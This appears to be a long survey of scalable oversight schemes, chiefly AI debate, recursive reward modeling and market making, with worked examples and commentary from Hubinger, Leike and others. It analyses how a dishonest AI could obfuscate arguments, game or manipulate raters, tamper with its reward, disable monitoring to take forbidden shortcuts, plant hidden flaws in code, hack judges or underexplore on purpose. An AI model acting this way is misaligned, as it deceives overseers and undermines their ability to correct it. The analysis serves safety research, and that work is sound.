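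A liar who made an ambiguous claim would later pick whichever meaning helped it most. Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of the liar, saved just after it made the claim, that doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack. If the answers are consistent, they commit the liar to one meaning, and the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that this meaning makes false. Otherwise, the honest debater shows the inconsistent answers to the judge as evidence. In theory, cross-examination also enlarges the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP.

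### Loops, and paying to pursue a claim

Circular arguments are easier to expose in debate than in HCH. A person in the HCH tree who is asked for 2 × 100 can't tell that somebody above them was asked for 100 + 100. In debate, Bob sees the whole exchange and can point out to the judge that Alice is using her first claim to support itself.

But a dishonest debater can still waste time when the rules choose at random whose objection to follow. It may raise the same question whenever it gets control, and the debate may never reach something H can judge. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a remedy called recursion payments. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends and the judge decides. If only one would, that debater gives up the points and chooses which claim to pursue.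 If both would, the rules pick one of them at random.

Suppose the fee is 0.01 of the value of a win. An honest debater who is three rounds from a claim that H can check will pay 0.03 to reach it. A dishonest debater who stalls pays the same fee every round without getting closer to a win, and after a hundred rounds has spent the entire prize. When both debaters offer to pay, a draw decides who gets control, so the dishonest debater has only a 1 in 32 chance of keeping it for five draws in a row.

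*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a different scoring rule for arguments that don't divide neatly into parts. The human judges each new contribution assuming that nobody will defeat it. A debater gains one point for an objection that looks decisive against the previous argument, gains nothing for conceding or being unconvincing, and loses two points if the next objection defeats its own. A bad objection that looks decisive therefore loses the debater more points than it gains once the opponent exposes it. However, the scores no longer add up to zero, so equilibria are no longer guaranteed to all have the same value.

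### Nobody knows what optimal play looks like

Hubinger's main objection to debate, which led him to prefer HCH, is that debate's optimum is opaque. Trusting optimal debate would require confidence about superhuman play in a game where people assess arbitrary strings of characters. He also doubts debate's central claim, because false statements may be easier to defend than true ones if they offer fewer points of attack or sound better. In *AI safety via market making*, he mentions that deceptive equilibria are possible, in which false arguments convince the human more than true ones do.

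Irving and colleagues had already raised an extreme version of this worry, in which a strong model finds words that take over the judge's mind. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to be enough, so an attack would need several turns and Bob could win by pointing it out. That works only if Bob gets to speak while the judge can still evaluate what he says. A reader replying to Hubinger proposed restricting the debaters to a fixed library of sentences that people wrote in advance, or to quotations from human texts. This would make optimal play much easier to reason about, but it would exclude most of what a superhuman debater might usefully say.

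Theorists have partly answered the objection. They can now describe exactly what optimal play is when the judge is a specified procedure, and later protocols come with proofs about which strategies win. Nobody has answered the objection for a human judge reading free text.

### An optimal debater may ignore the question

The January 2021 post *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* describes a problem that would remain even if the judge believed only true statements. In its example, two debaters are asked what 2 + 2 is. Alice answers 4, while Bob ignores the question, describes something people could do immediately to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues convincingly that rewarding his reply is best for the world. A judge who cares about consequences would choose Bob's reply.

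The judge can read Bob's advice whoever wins, but Alice should still lose because the verdict is also a training signal. The post gives the example of a burning building where someone asks when to have lunch. One debater says there is a fire, and the other suggests one o'clock. Almost any judge would pick the first, to encourage debaters to mention fires. With very capable debaters, some piece of information is always more valuable than the answer to the question, so if replies have a limited length, optimal ones will give that information instead of the answer.

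The author was more than 99 percent confident that this affects optimal play before judges who care about consequences, but much less sure how much it matters in practice. The author explicitly did not claim that debate is unaligned in the limit, since a system that always told people the most useful thing they could hear would be a fine outcome. The problem arises before that limit, when developers can no longer steer training by choosing the questions, and a debater can bring up a falsehood it favors whatever the topic.

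Most of the fixes in the post fail by the author's own account. Throwing away the debaters' replies during training doesn't help, because the judge still cares about the signal. A judge who follows rules regardless of consequences might be argued out of doing so, and people might not want that judge's values in the system. A third agent who pleads for the rules might occasionally sway the judge, but the author thinks this would be highly unreliable at best, since a debater would already have used any plea that was likely to succeed. Limiting answers to yes or no largely works in practice, but it restricts what the system can say, which is dangerous when the only safe reply is that the question rests on a mistake.

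One reader argued that if ignoring the question is good for the world, there is no problem, and if it is bad, a rational judge won't reward it. The author replied that no human judge is fully rational, and that the two cases would look alike from outside. If good debaters sometimes ignore the question for good reasons, it is harder to notice when a bad debater has manipulated a judge into accepting a non-answer. That reply seems right, and it limits the honest-equilibrium claim, because an honest debater may not answer the question when the judge is a human with their own values. The author expected less trouble from formats in which judges see only one small step of the argument, because they are unlikely to see the case for breaking the rules.

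### Obfuscated arguments

In the sum, Bob always knew which partial total was false. Barnes and Christiano found that a liar can often construct an argument in which the honest debater can't find the false step. Their simplest case concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Quick tests show that it isn't prime without finding its factors, and nobody has managed to factor it.

The honest debater says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, arguing that a test T classes it as composite, that a lemma L is true, and that L implies T never makes such a mistake. The liar says that there are no such factors, picks a number X in the middle of the range where a factor might be, and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims must be false, but can't say which without knowing where the factors are.

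The honest debater can only tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, but the liar can say the same about the honest debater's proof. Splitting the claims further doesn't help, because each narrower claim that no factor lies in some small range is almost certainly true. A judge who checks one will almost always find it correct, and every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct too.

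Barnes and Christiano don't think that this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and testing for primality is easy. Their worry is that there is a general recipe. In formal logic it goes as follows. The liar wants to prove a false statement F, and picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true. The argument has two steps, "A" and "A implies F", and exactly one of them is false. The liar defends each step the same way, with a fresh even-chance statement B for the first and C for the second:

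- For "A", the steps are "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A".
- For "A implies F", the steps are "C implies (A implies F)" and "if C implies (A implies F), then A implies F".

Exactly one of these four steps is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 steps, only one of which is false. A judge who checked ten at random would have about a 1 percent chance of finding it.

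This happened in practice when people debated physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when an iceberg with an air bubble in it melts. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they can tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments on the same questions were also long, with more than twenty steps in a tree that the debaters had only partly filled in, and a mistake at any one of many steps would have invalidated them. A judge therefore can't identify the dishonest debater by the length or complexity of an argument.

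A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the evidence might be something the honest debater can't put into words, like a physicist's sense that a certain approach always gets messy. Another suggestion was to have both debaters write out their entire arguments in advance, so that each could search the other's for an unsupported sentence. This works only for arguments short enough to write down in full.

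They concluded that H can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw by searching, or sturdy enough to survive a few flaws. This qualifies the condition on the judge. The proof that debate reaches a huge class of problems assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor RSA-2048. The liar's trick therefore fails at the true optimum over all functions, but it succeeds against any honest debater that people can train, because that debater's computing power is limited.

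### Doubly-efficient debate

The original debate proofs let the honest debater simulate exponentially many steps of a computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this by accounting for the honest debater's computation as well as the judge's. Its protocols are designed so that the honest debater needs only a modest amount of computation, even if the dishonest debater uses far more.

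The theory has two provers, A and B, and a verifier V. All three can consult an oracle, a black box that stands for human judgment and answers questions such as whether a sentence is misleading. The task is a long computation that consults the oracle. In outline, A lays out the computation, B points to a step that A got wrong, and V checks only that step. For the sum, A would write down all seven additions, B would point to 7 + 4 = 17, and a person would do that one addition.

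The provers learn by self-play on the protocol's zero-sum game. When a prover consults the oracle, it predicts a person's answer from what it learned in pretraining or earlier games, but when the verifier consults the oracle, a person answers. The human time required therefore depends on the number of questions the verifier asks, which in the main theorem stays constant however long the computation is. At equilibrium, a prover that follows the computation correctly wins, with work that grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

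A second version allows for chance. If each step of a simulation includes some randomness, a dishonest Alice can choose the outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018. The newer protocol handles it, provided that the final result doesn't change much when the probabilities of the individual human judgments change slightly.

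The theorem also assumes that some computation, made of steps people can judge, leads to the right answer and is short enough for a model to carry out, and that the provers predict human judgments well. Obfuscation fails under these conditions because B can check A's steps one at a time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the computation may be too long. A model may reach an answer in a few steps of its own, while the version in steps a person could judge is too long for it ever to write out. The debaters then have to explore the long version selectively, by splitting problems into subproblems as in the sum, which again allows arguments whose flaw neither side can find.

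### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover can then challenge a particular estimate, and the process repeats on that subclaim until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge.

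With RSA-2048, the estimator can rate "no factor below X" and "no factor above X" at 50 percent each. To gain anything, the liar now has to show that one of these ratings is wrong, which requires knowing where the factors are. The debater who built the argument now has to find its flaw, so a liar no longer benefits from not knowing where the flaw is.

The main result is that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent uses, so honesty is rewarded at equilibrium even between evenly matched models. This requires a stability assumption, which says roughly that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. An argument with a thousand steps, all of which must hold, violates it, because lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99.9 percent lowers the probability that they all hold to about 37 percent. An honest prover with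 such an argument may lose. Without stability, true claims may fail to win, but the protocol still discourages false ones. Debate is then less useful on those questions, which is better than if it rewarded lying.

It is unknown whether stable arguments exist for the questions people care about. Mathematical proofs are often long chains in which every link matters, whereas a doctor's case for a diagnosis may rest on several signs, none of them decisive. Irving and colleagues had a different worry about this second kind of argument, that debate follows one line of evidence at a time. They thought a debater could summarize all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of it, which works perfectly when the parts combine by simple addition but may not otherwise.

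All of these results describe equilibria, and a model may never reach one if it doesn't try the strategies that would be rewarded. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "exploration guarantees" as a key assumption, meaning some assurance that the debaters aren't deliberately avoiding high-scoring behavior so that training can't reinforce it. The judge is the other weak point. A July 2026 research update on models trained to debate by reinforcement learning reported more accurate proposals, along with "judge hacking".

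## Recursive reward modeling and the judgment of an assisted user

Unlike debate, recursive reward modeling may have no opponent to challenge a false answer, so such an answer earns a high score whenever the user believes it. To guard against this, the scheme gives the user help from earlier agents, and what it converges to depends on what the user rates highest with that help.

### The highest-rated answer

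*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Jan Leike and five colleagues, gives the example of a fantasy novel to illustrate this help. Rating a novel is slow because the user has to read the whole book. Assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing a novel. The user trains the assistants in the same way, by rating their work.

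The limit is easy to derive for one-step tasks, in which the agent gives one answer and receives one rating. Let r(Q, a; N) be the rating that H gives to answer a to question Q with help from an earlier agent N. The reward model R tries to predict that rating. With unlimited ratings of every possible answer, and a large enough model (a lookup table would do), the best R is

R(Q, a) = r(Q, a; N).

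If H would sometimes rate the same answer differently, R can learn the average. The new agent M receives R(Q, M(Q)) as its reward, so the optimal agent gives

M(Q) = the answer a for which r(Q, a; N) is highest.

The result now depends only on H's ratings, not on the reward model R. But the highest-rated answer is chosen from every possible answer, including ones that no person would write and H has never rated, so R has to be right about strange answers as well as ordinary ones. The paper reproduces an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's predicted score kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. If the reward model keeps learning alongside the agent, the user can correct such errors as they appear. At the optimum, R matches H's ratings exactly, including H's errors.

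Several answers can also tie for the highest rating. Hubinger's test requires every optimal model to be trying to do what we want, so the scheme fails the test if H rates a manipulative answer as highly as the best honest one.

### A tree with models in it

The helper is also a trained agent. Write M′ for the agent that helps H rate M, and M″ for the agent that helps H rate M′. Then

M(Q) = the answer a for which r(Q, a; M′) is highest,

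M′(Q) = the answer a for which r(Q, a; M″) is highest,

and so on, down to an agent that H rated alone. In imitative amplification, each model gives the same answers as a human consulting the next model, so we can replace the models with humans one by one until only humans are left. We can't do that here. M gives the answer that H would rate highest, which H might never have thought of, so there are models at every level of the tree.

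Hubinger draws this tree with the newest model at the top. H is below it, rating its answers while consulting M′, and H appears again below M′, consulting M″. Hubinger draws a matching tree for approval-based amplification, in which M learns directly from the ratings of H consulting M. For one-step tasks the two trees are equivalent, because a perfect reward model returns exactly H's rating.

Hubinger points out that this limit differs from the answer HCH would rate highest, because H's helpers are maximizers too, and each may have learned to please whoever rated it. Developers who wanted the answer HCH would rate highest could train one model to approximate HCH and then train another to maximize the first model's approval. Predicting what the approval tree would do requires predicting the behavior of many models, each maximizing the approval of a different subtree. Hubinger thinks it would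 be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is aligned, especially since the models may game the ratings.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* compares the hierarchy to a company in which managers only evaluate their direct reports and adjust their pay. The user instructs the chief executive and also teaches people at every rank. If all the employees are very competent, the company can solve problems that no individual could solve or even evaluate quickly. The user does a smaller share of the evaluation as the hierarchy grows.

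Under performance pay, people neglect whatever their manager doesn't look at, and the comparison suggests a similar problem here. If the user and the assistants forget to rate some aspect of the work, the next agent may do anything with it. For example, if they rate a novel only on plot, grammar and character, the agent could copy somebody else's book. The paper suggests having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for omissions.

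### Two ways to rate a sum

So far r could be any rating. The limit depends on the instructions H follows when rating, as the list 3, 8, 5, 2, 9, 1, 7, 4 shows. H can still add only two numbers at a time. Let A₁ be an agent for adding pairs, A₂ an agent for adding lists of four, and A₃ an agent for adding the whole list.

Suppose H rates A₃'s answer by how close it is to H's own. Before looking at A₃'s answer, H asks A₂ for the sums of the two halves, gets 18 and 21, and writes down 39. The rating is minus the distance between the two answers, so 39 gets the highest rating, 0, while 41 gets −2 and 45 gets −6.

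In general, this rule sets the rating to −d(a, Amp(N)(Q)), with d and Amp defined as for imitative amplification. Maximizing the rating then minimizes the imitation loss, so M copies Amp(N). If M is also its own helper, the fixed point is M = Amp(M), which is HCH under the same conditions as before. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* uses this equivalence to extend its result to approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling.

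Now suppose H rates answers by apparent quality. H reads A₃'s answer and working, checks any addition of two numbers, and gives a mark out of ten for how convincing it all is. Suppose also that H finds round numbers slightly easier to believe. "39, because the halves come to 18 and 21" gets an eight. "40, because the halves come to 20 and 20" passes the same check, since 20 + 20 is 40, and gets a nine. If nothing scores higher, the optimal agent answers 40, which is wrong because of H's rating, even though training worked perfectly.

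Help from A₂ can fix this error. If H asks A₂ for the sum of the first half and A₂ answers 18, H can give "40" a zero, and 39 gets the higher rating. But A₂ also learned from H's ratings, and if H had rated its work by appearance, without consulting A₁, A₂ would have learned to say that each half comes to 20. It would then confirm the wrong total and make H doubt the right one. The error disappears only if H checks A₂'s answers with A₁'s help and A₁'s answers by adding the pairs.

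The paper compares the case where this works to a proof by induction. If the simplest agent is aligned, and each aligned agent lets the user train another aligned one, then all of them are aligned. The paper calls the accumulation of errors an important open question, and suggests dampening these errors by using groups of agents or agents that specifically look for mistakes.

An assistant that looks for mistakes doesn't have to redo the sum. In the paper's simplest version of the recursion, A₂ proposes a behavior x, A₁ responds with y, and the user's verdict on the pair is φ(x, y), which is either true or false. The aim is to solve

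∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

meaning that there is an x which the user accepts whatever y is. If x is "40, because the halves come to 20 and 20", then y could be "the first half is 11 + 7", and H rejects x. This is close to debate, but H also rates y as a piece of assistance, and A₁ learns from that rating.

H's mistakes matter more under the appearance rule than in HCH. A person in the tree who writes their own answer will only occasionally happen to write a false one that would fool them. An agent that maximizes the rating over all possible answers will find such an answer if it scores higher than the truth. One remedy is to correct for the rater's known mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modeling what raters believe about an AI system's behavior to interpret their feedback. In the example, a developer who knew that H favors round numbers could subtract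 the extra mark. However, the developer has to know which mistakes H makes, and an optimal agent would exploit any that remain uncorrected.

### Rating by closeness after seeing the answer

The closeness rule seems to offer the safety of HCH with ratings in place of written answers. Developers could ask H to write an answer before seeing the model's, then rate how close the model's answer is. Hubinger is skeptical that this prevents the model from gaming the rating, because H still sees the model's answer before rating it, and that could change how H thinks about the question. For example, suppose H has written 39, and the model's answer is 40, with a note that people who get 39 have usually dropped a one. H may decide that the answer should have been 40 and rate the model's answer as a perfect match. H is most likely to be swayed on questions where H was least sure, which are the questions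 where an independent rating matters most.

For a sum, a program could compare H's answer with the model's, and H would never need to see the model's answer. But then H is only supplying answers for the model to copy, which is imitative amplification again. If the question is whether a drug trial is ethical, something has to decide whether two differently worded essays agree. A language model could do that, but training would then reward the agent for exploiting the language model's mistakes.

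Even if people could apply the closeness rule, it would give up the main attraction of reward modeling, because a perfect imitator can only do as well as the source it copies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion with the help of move 37 of one game, which no human would have recommended. A teacher who rated moves by closeness to their own choice would have marked it down. Under the appearance rule, the teacher can rate such a move highly if they recognize its merits afterwards, but they can also rate a convincing mistake highly.

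### Tasks with many steps

Leike and colleagues also wanted agents to do longer tasks, such as running experiments and writing a paper about them. In a long task, the agent tries to maximize its total reward over many actions. The user rates outcomes, and the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions produced them, which is called the credit assignment problem. For example, a user can rate the outcome of a game of Go without knowing which moves decided it.

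In approval-based amplification, the model maximizes approval of only its current step, so credit assignment falls to the user, who has to judge whether each step will turn out well. Someone who can't do a backflip could still teach an agent to do one this way, but would probably discourage a plan whose early steps look pointless. Maximizing approval one step at a time has a safety benefit, because many kinds of bad behavior help an agent only after several steps. For example, an agent that plans ahead may have reason to disable its monitoring system now so that it can take forbidden shortcuts later.

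An agent that plans ahead may also have reason to interfere with the rating process by influencing the user's feedback, the reward model's observations, the code that runs the reward model, or the memory that stores the score. In *Super Mario World*, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could write itself a higher score. The paper proposes agents that predict the results of their actions and evaluate those results with their *current* reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by planning to change the function, because it judges the resulting future by the old one.

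The paper argues that if there is at least one acceptable way to do the task, a suitable reward function exists in principle. That function rewards the agent only if everything it has done so far belongs to the set of acceptable histories, so every optimal agent stays within that set. This shows that a reward function can express what the user wants, but not that the user's ratings would produce the right one. To produce it, the user has to recognize every unacceptable history, including those that the agent has made look acceptable.

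Hubinger therefore treats the limit for long tasks as partly unknown. He can describe the tree's structure, but each model in it results from "perfect reward modeling", and nobody knows exactly what one round of that would produce. The agent might trick the user, and the reward model might itself start optimizing for something.

He adds that the models in the tree might "jockey for control" if they assign different values to the final output. For example, one agent might summarize a business plan for H while another checks its costs. If each is rewarded only for how useful H finds its report, neither has a reason to favor or oppose the plan. If their goals extend to what happens after H's decision, the summarizer may favor the plan and play down its risks, while the checker may oppose it and exaggerate its costs. H would get worse advice, so the tree would become less capable as well as less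 safe. Requiring each model to care only about its current episode would prevent this. Hubinger thinks this restriction may be much harder to verify than one limiting a model's concern to a single step, because it is potentially a less natural way for a model to behave.

### Why judging might be easier than producing

The case for this limit begins with the assumption that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". For example, a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once can be extremely hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. Most computer scientists believe a large class of problems has this property.

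Leike, by then at OpenAI, argued more fully in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than doing it. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones that they couldn't build. Companies can assess employees' performance in much less time than the employees spend doing their jobs. Scientific papers are harder to evaluate, but Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than a thousand hours to write and about twelve hours in total for four people to review. Separate committees still agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject.

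That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 62.5 percent of the time. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. The result suggests that reviewers detect something real about a paper with about a hundredth of the effort it takes to write one, but not that they can tell whether the paper is correct.

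If judging a result is easier than producing it, a user helped by an agent has an advantage over a similarly capable agent doing the task. The user can then supervise harder tasks and train better assistants without being able to do the tasks. Leike became more optimistic about this after a model's critiques helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they found alone. Hubinger accepts that if people are much better at recognizing good ideas than having them, the approval tree could outperform HCH. But he points out that an idea may seem compelling at first and turn out to be useless when somebody tries it. If it takes a long time to find this out, the scheme will look better than it is.

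The assumption has exceptions. For a yes-or-no question, judging an answer is as hard as producing it, though the paper argues that asking for an explanation as well restores the advantage. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave the example that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. An audience member replied that digital signatures work the other way, since anyone can check one but only the holder of the secret key can easily make one. Leike claims that academic research, including research on AI alignment, is easier to judge than to produce.

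The 2022 essay acknowledges a bigger problem, which is that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. A malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the code. If running the code is too dangerous, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw. This problem matters a great deal at the optimum, where H rates the paper that H would rate highest out of all possible papers. Conference reviewers rate the papers that people happened to write, so experience with those is weak evidence of how well H would judge the optimal one. Leike's example of dietary supplements is a closer comparison, because buyers can't test what is in the bottle and the market is often full of products that don't do what they claim.

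Another problem arises when the agent knows something it can't explain. Leike discusses a hypothetical system that predicts biological processes accurately and uses its predictions to design a drug, but can't tell people why the drug works. Trials would not reveal side effects that take many years to appear. Even with an equally capable assistant, the user can't tell whether the drug is safe. In such cases, Leike would reject work that comes without adequate evidence, even if it is correct. At optimum, H rates unsupported claims low, and the agent gives the best answer it can support to H's satisfaction. Rejecting unsupported work makes the system less useful, and the system is safe only if H can tell good support from bad.

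Leike doesn't expect recursive reward modeling to work for arbitrarily capable systems. He writes that it only has to scale far enough to supervise a large amount of alignment research, which could then find better methods. He also wants people to keep evaluating systems after deployment, and to be able to check each assistant's work separately before relying on it for a harder judgment. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) prefers to describe the problem as supervising AI on hard tasks rather than supervising an agent smarter than its supervisors. On this more modest plan, developers would have to stop optimizing before agents become too good at finding H's mistakes, and they would need a way to tell when that point was near.

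## Market making and the human's settled belief

Recursive reward modeling uses the user's rating even if one more fact would have changed it. Market making instead aims at H's reflective verdict, the belief H would hold once no further argument could change it. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, June 2020) describes how to train a model to report that verdict directly.

### The procedure and its two losses

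For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new drug is safe, M starts by predicting p₀, the probability it expects H to give to "yes" at the end. M updates its prediction to p₁, p₂ and so on after each of the adversary's arguments, which may push it in either direction. The adversary can ask M anything while looking for the argument that will move M's prediction furthest. Once the predictions settle, H reads all the arguments and states a final probability, p*.

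With the usual logarithmic score for probabilities, one can write Hubinger's two losses at step t as

M: −p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

Adversary: −|pₜ − pₜ₋₁|

M's loss is lowest when its prediction pₜ equals p*, the belief H settles on. If M is uncertain about p*, its best prediction is the expected value of p*. The adversary's loss depends only on two neighboring predictions, so a true argument and a false one give it the same loss if they change M's prediction in the same way.

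Suppose M starts at 50 percent for the drug. The adversary reports that no patient died in the trial, and M moves to 80. The adversary adds that the trial had only forty patients, and M drops to 40. No further argument moves M. H reads both arguments and says 40 percent. The adversary earns 0.3 for the first move and 0.4 for the second, while M is penalized for predicting 50 and 80. After many such questions, M learns that a report of a trial without deaths tends to be followed by a caveat. It starts at 40 percent and stays there when the adversary reports that nobody died, because it is predicting what H will think after reading every argument.

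The deployed M answers without needing arguments. Hubinger doesn't expect the discarded adversary to be very useful by itself, because its target keeps changing as M learns from its arguments.

A probability alone isn't very helpful because M will sometimes be wrong, so Hubinger extends the scheme to open questions. M gives a probability to every text that H might write as an answer, and the adversary tries to change those probabilities. To sum the list 3, 8, 5, 2, 9, 1, 7, 4, the adversary can add two numbers in each argument. H reaches 39 after seven arguments, so M learns to answer 39 immediately. A commenter objected that debate needs far fewer steps on a long list. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite M's own predictions for the two halves of the list, so short transcripts could settle much harder questions. The commenter worried that H would then have to trust M on sums H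 can't check, including M's wrong answers early in training, and that two wrong answers might support each other.

### The market analogy

Hubinger uses a prediction market to explain why this should work. Here the market is on whether H will end up believing that the drug is safe. A "yes" share costs p dollars and pays one dollar if H does, and a "no" share costs 1 − p dollars and pays one dollar if H doesn't. A trader has ten dollars, too little to affect the price, but can show H one argument.

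If the price is 40 cents, $10 buys 25 "yes" shares. If the trader's argument raises the probability to 60 percent, the shares are worth $15 on average, for a profit of $5. In general, raising the probability from p to q earns (q − p)/p per dollar, and lowering it earns (p − q)/(1 − p). The trader's profit therefore grows with the distance between H's new belief and the price.

Suppose the price stays at 40 cents while many such traders are looking for arguments. Then none of them has found an argument that would move H far, or they would have used it. Hubinger concludes that the price approximates what H would believe after hearing all possible arguments, even though nobody has made them yet. In training, M sets the price and the adversary is the trader.

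A real procedure allows only a limited number of arguments. But once M's predictions have stopped changing, the adversary should have no single argument left that could move M much further.

The payment rule resembles an older proposal by Katja Grace, "How to buy a truth from a liar", which pays an untrustworthy expert whenever their information changes the buyer's mind. Christiano eventually rejected it because a liar who plans ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to be paid more. For example, a report might raise and lower the buyer's confidence several times and leave it ten points from where it started. An expert who hands over the whole report is paid for ten points of movement, but one who hands it over page by page might be paid for sixty.

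Hubinger's remedy is a myopic adversary, which optimizes only for how far its current argument moves M. Such an adversary would give all the evidence on one side at once, since holding some back would make the current movement smaller. In the next round, it would do the same for the other side.

### The case for the reflective verdict

The best argument for market making is that it rewards correcting a half-truth. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer thinks an event has a 10 percent chance. One fact raises this to 40 percent, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20. A seller who knows both facts and is paid for how useful the information looks when the buyer receives it will mention only the first. In market making, the adversary can earn more by adding the second fact,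 so a well-trained M predicts 20 percent from the start.

The adversary can also help with mistakes that every copy of H in HCH would share. If H believes that 7 + 4 is 12, the adversary is rewarded for finding an order of adding the numbers that changes H's answer from 40 to 39.

Hubinger also prefers this limit to debate's because H hears about every potentially convincing position, not only two. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a debater's opening answer must beat every other answer the opponent might choose, though only one at a time. If H would prefer Alaska to Bali, Bali to Hawaii, and Hawaii to Alaska, any answer a debater chooses loses to one of the others. In market making, H can read the arguments for all three together and notice that these preferences are circular.

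Hubinger also borrows cross-examination from debate, so the adversary can question saved copies of itself. If an earlier argument relied on a forged trial report, exposing the forgery moves M's prediction back and earns the adversary a reward. Once M learns that forgeries are usually exposed, they no longer move its prediction, so the adversary gains nothing from them. Cross-examination only discourages lies that a later argument can expose.

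Market making is limited by how many arguments H can read. The commenter who raised the problem of long sums thought that M would at best learn to predict H's belief after the most relevant arguments that fit in the transcript. In practice the result would be worse, because the adversary looks for the most persuasive arguments in a particular direction, not the most relevant ones. H also has to work out the right answer from these arguments, whereas a debate judge only has to say which side argued better.

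Hubinger told another commenter that even if training converged exactly to H's belief, he wasn't sure the answer would be good. He thought the result was probably better than debate's because it isn't limited to two sides, but added, "I don't believe that very strongly." For him, the main attraction was getting a result similar to debate's from models that are easier to keep myopic.

### Coins that never run out

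In the discussion under Hubinger's post, a commenter's strongest objection was that training might not settle on the truth. In the commenter's example, N coins are flipped, M and the adversary can see all of them, and the question is how many came up heads. Each argument shows H one coin. H counts each known head as one and each unseen coin as half a head, which is reasonable if the adversary picks coins at random.

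Suppose there are a million coins, 500,300 of them heads, and H has time for twenty arguments, each showing one coin. H's initial estimate is 500,000. Each head shown raises the estimate by 0.5 and each tail lowers it by 0.5, so H's final answer will be between 499,990 and 500,010. M has access to the true count, but its loss rewards predicting H's answer, so M outputs about 500,000.

The adversary can keep earning rewards on this question by picking coins at random. M can't predict whether the next coin will be a head or a tail, so each one moves M's prediction by almost 0.5. If the adversary showed only heads, M would learn to start at 500,010, the arguments wouldn't move its prediction, and the adversary would earn nothing. The adversary would also earn nothing if M gave the true answer from the start and never changed it. Random choices earn more reward than either, so the adversary has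 no incentive to help M reach the truth.

The commenter suspected that the problem would remain even if H had time to see every coin, because the adversary might sometimes say nothing to keep M guessing. An example with a single coin shows how this could happen.

Suppose the coin came up heads, and the question is whether it did. H says 50 percent without seeing the coin and 100 percent after seeing it. The adversary gets one turn, and M predicts once before it and once after.

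- If M starts at 100 percent, expecting the adversary to show the coin, the adversary does better by saying nothing. H will say 50 percent, so M's second prediction drops to 50, and the adversary earns 0.5.
- If M starts at 50 percent, expecting silence, the adversary shows the coin and M moves to 100. The adversary again earns 0.5.

In the only equilibrium, the adversary shows the coin half the time and M starts at 75 percent. The adversary then earns 0.25 whatever it does. The deployed M would assign heads a 75 percent probability, even though it can observe that the coin came up heads.

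### What kind of myopia would fix this

Hubinger first replied that an adversary that sometimes says nothing is planning ahead, which his scheme doesn't allow. The commenter disagreed, arguing that the adversary earns a positive reward on average at every step, so it doesn't need to sacrifice anything now to gain more later.

Hubinger then explained that he meant "myopic" in a stronger sense, in which the adversary should choose the best argument for the current step while treating M as fixed. It should ignore the fact that M's earlier prediction depended on what M expected the adversary to do. He compared this to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. Evidential and updateless decision theory can also give weight to somebody having predicted the action. He thought that a myopic agent that reasoned in either of those ways could still be deceptive.

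His condition rules out an adversary that randomizes to influence M's predictions, but it isn't enough in the one-coin case. If M starts at 100 percent, silence is the best choice even for an adversary that treats M as fixed, because M's second prediction will drop to 50. M then learns to start at 50, the adversary goes back to showing the coin, and M returns to 100. The two models can keep cycling like the rock-paper-scissors players, even though neither plans ahead. M would stay at 100 after a silent turn if it predicted that the adversary would show the coin later, but after the last turn the adversary has no more chances to show it.

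The commenter also asked how anyone would train an adversary to be myopic in the causal sense. Hubinger suggested starting with a training method that doesn't reward looking ahead and adding checks that penalize looking ahead. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether this would work. The commenter thought the scheme would fail at this step, and guessed that M wouldn't learn to output the number of heads even with infinite data, a large enough model and unlimited exploration. By contrast, the commenter thought one could prove that debate reaches its equilibrium through self-play and that imitative amplification gets the coin question right.

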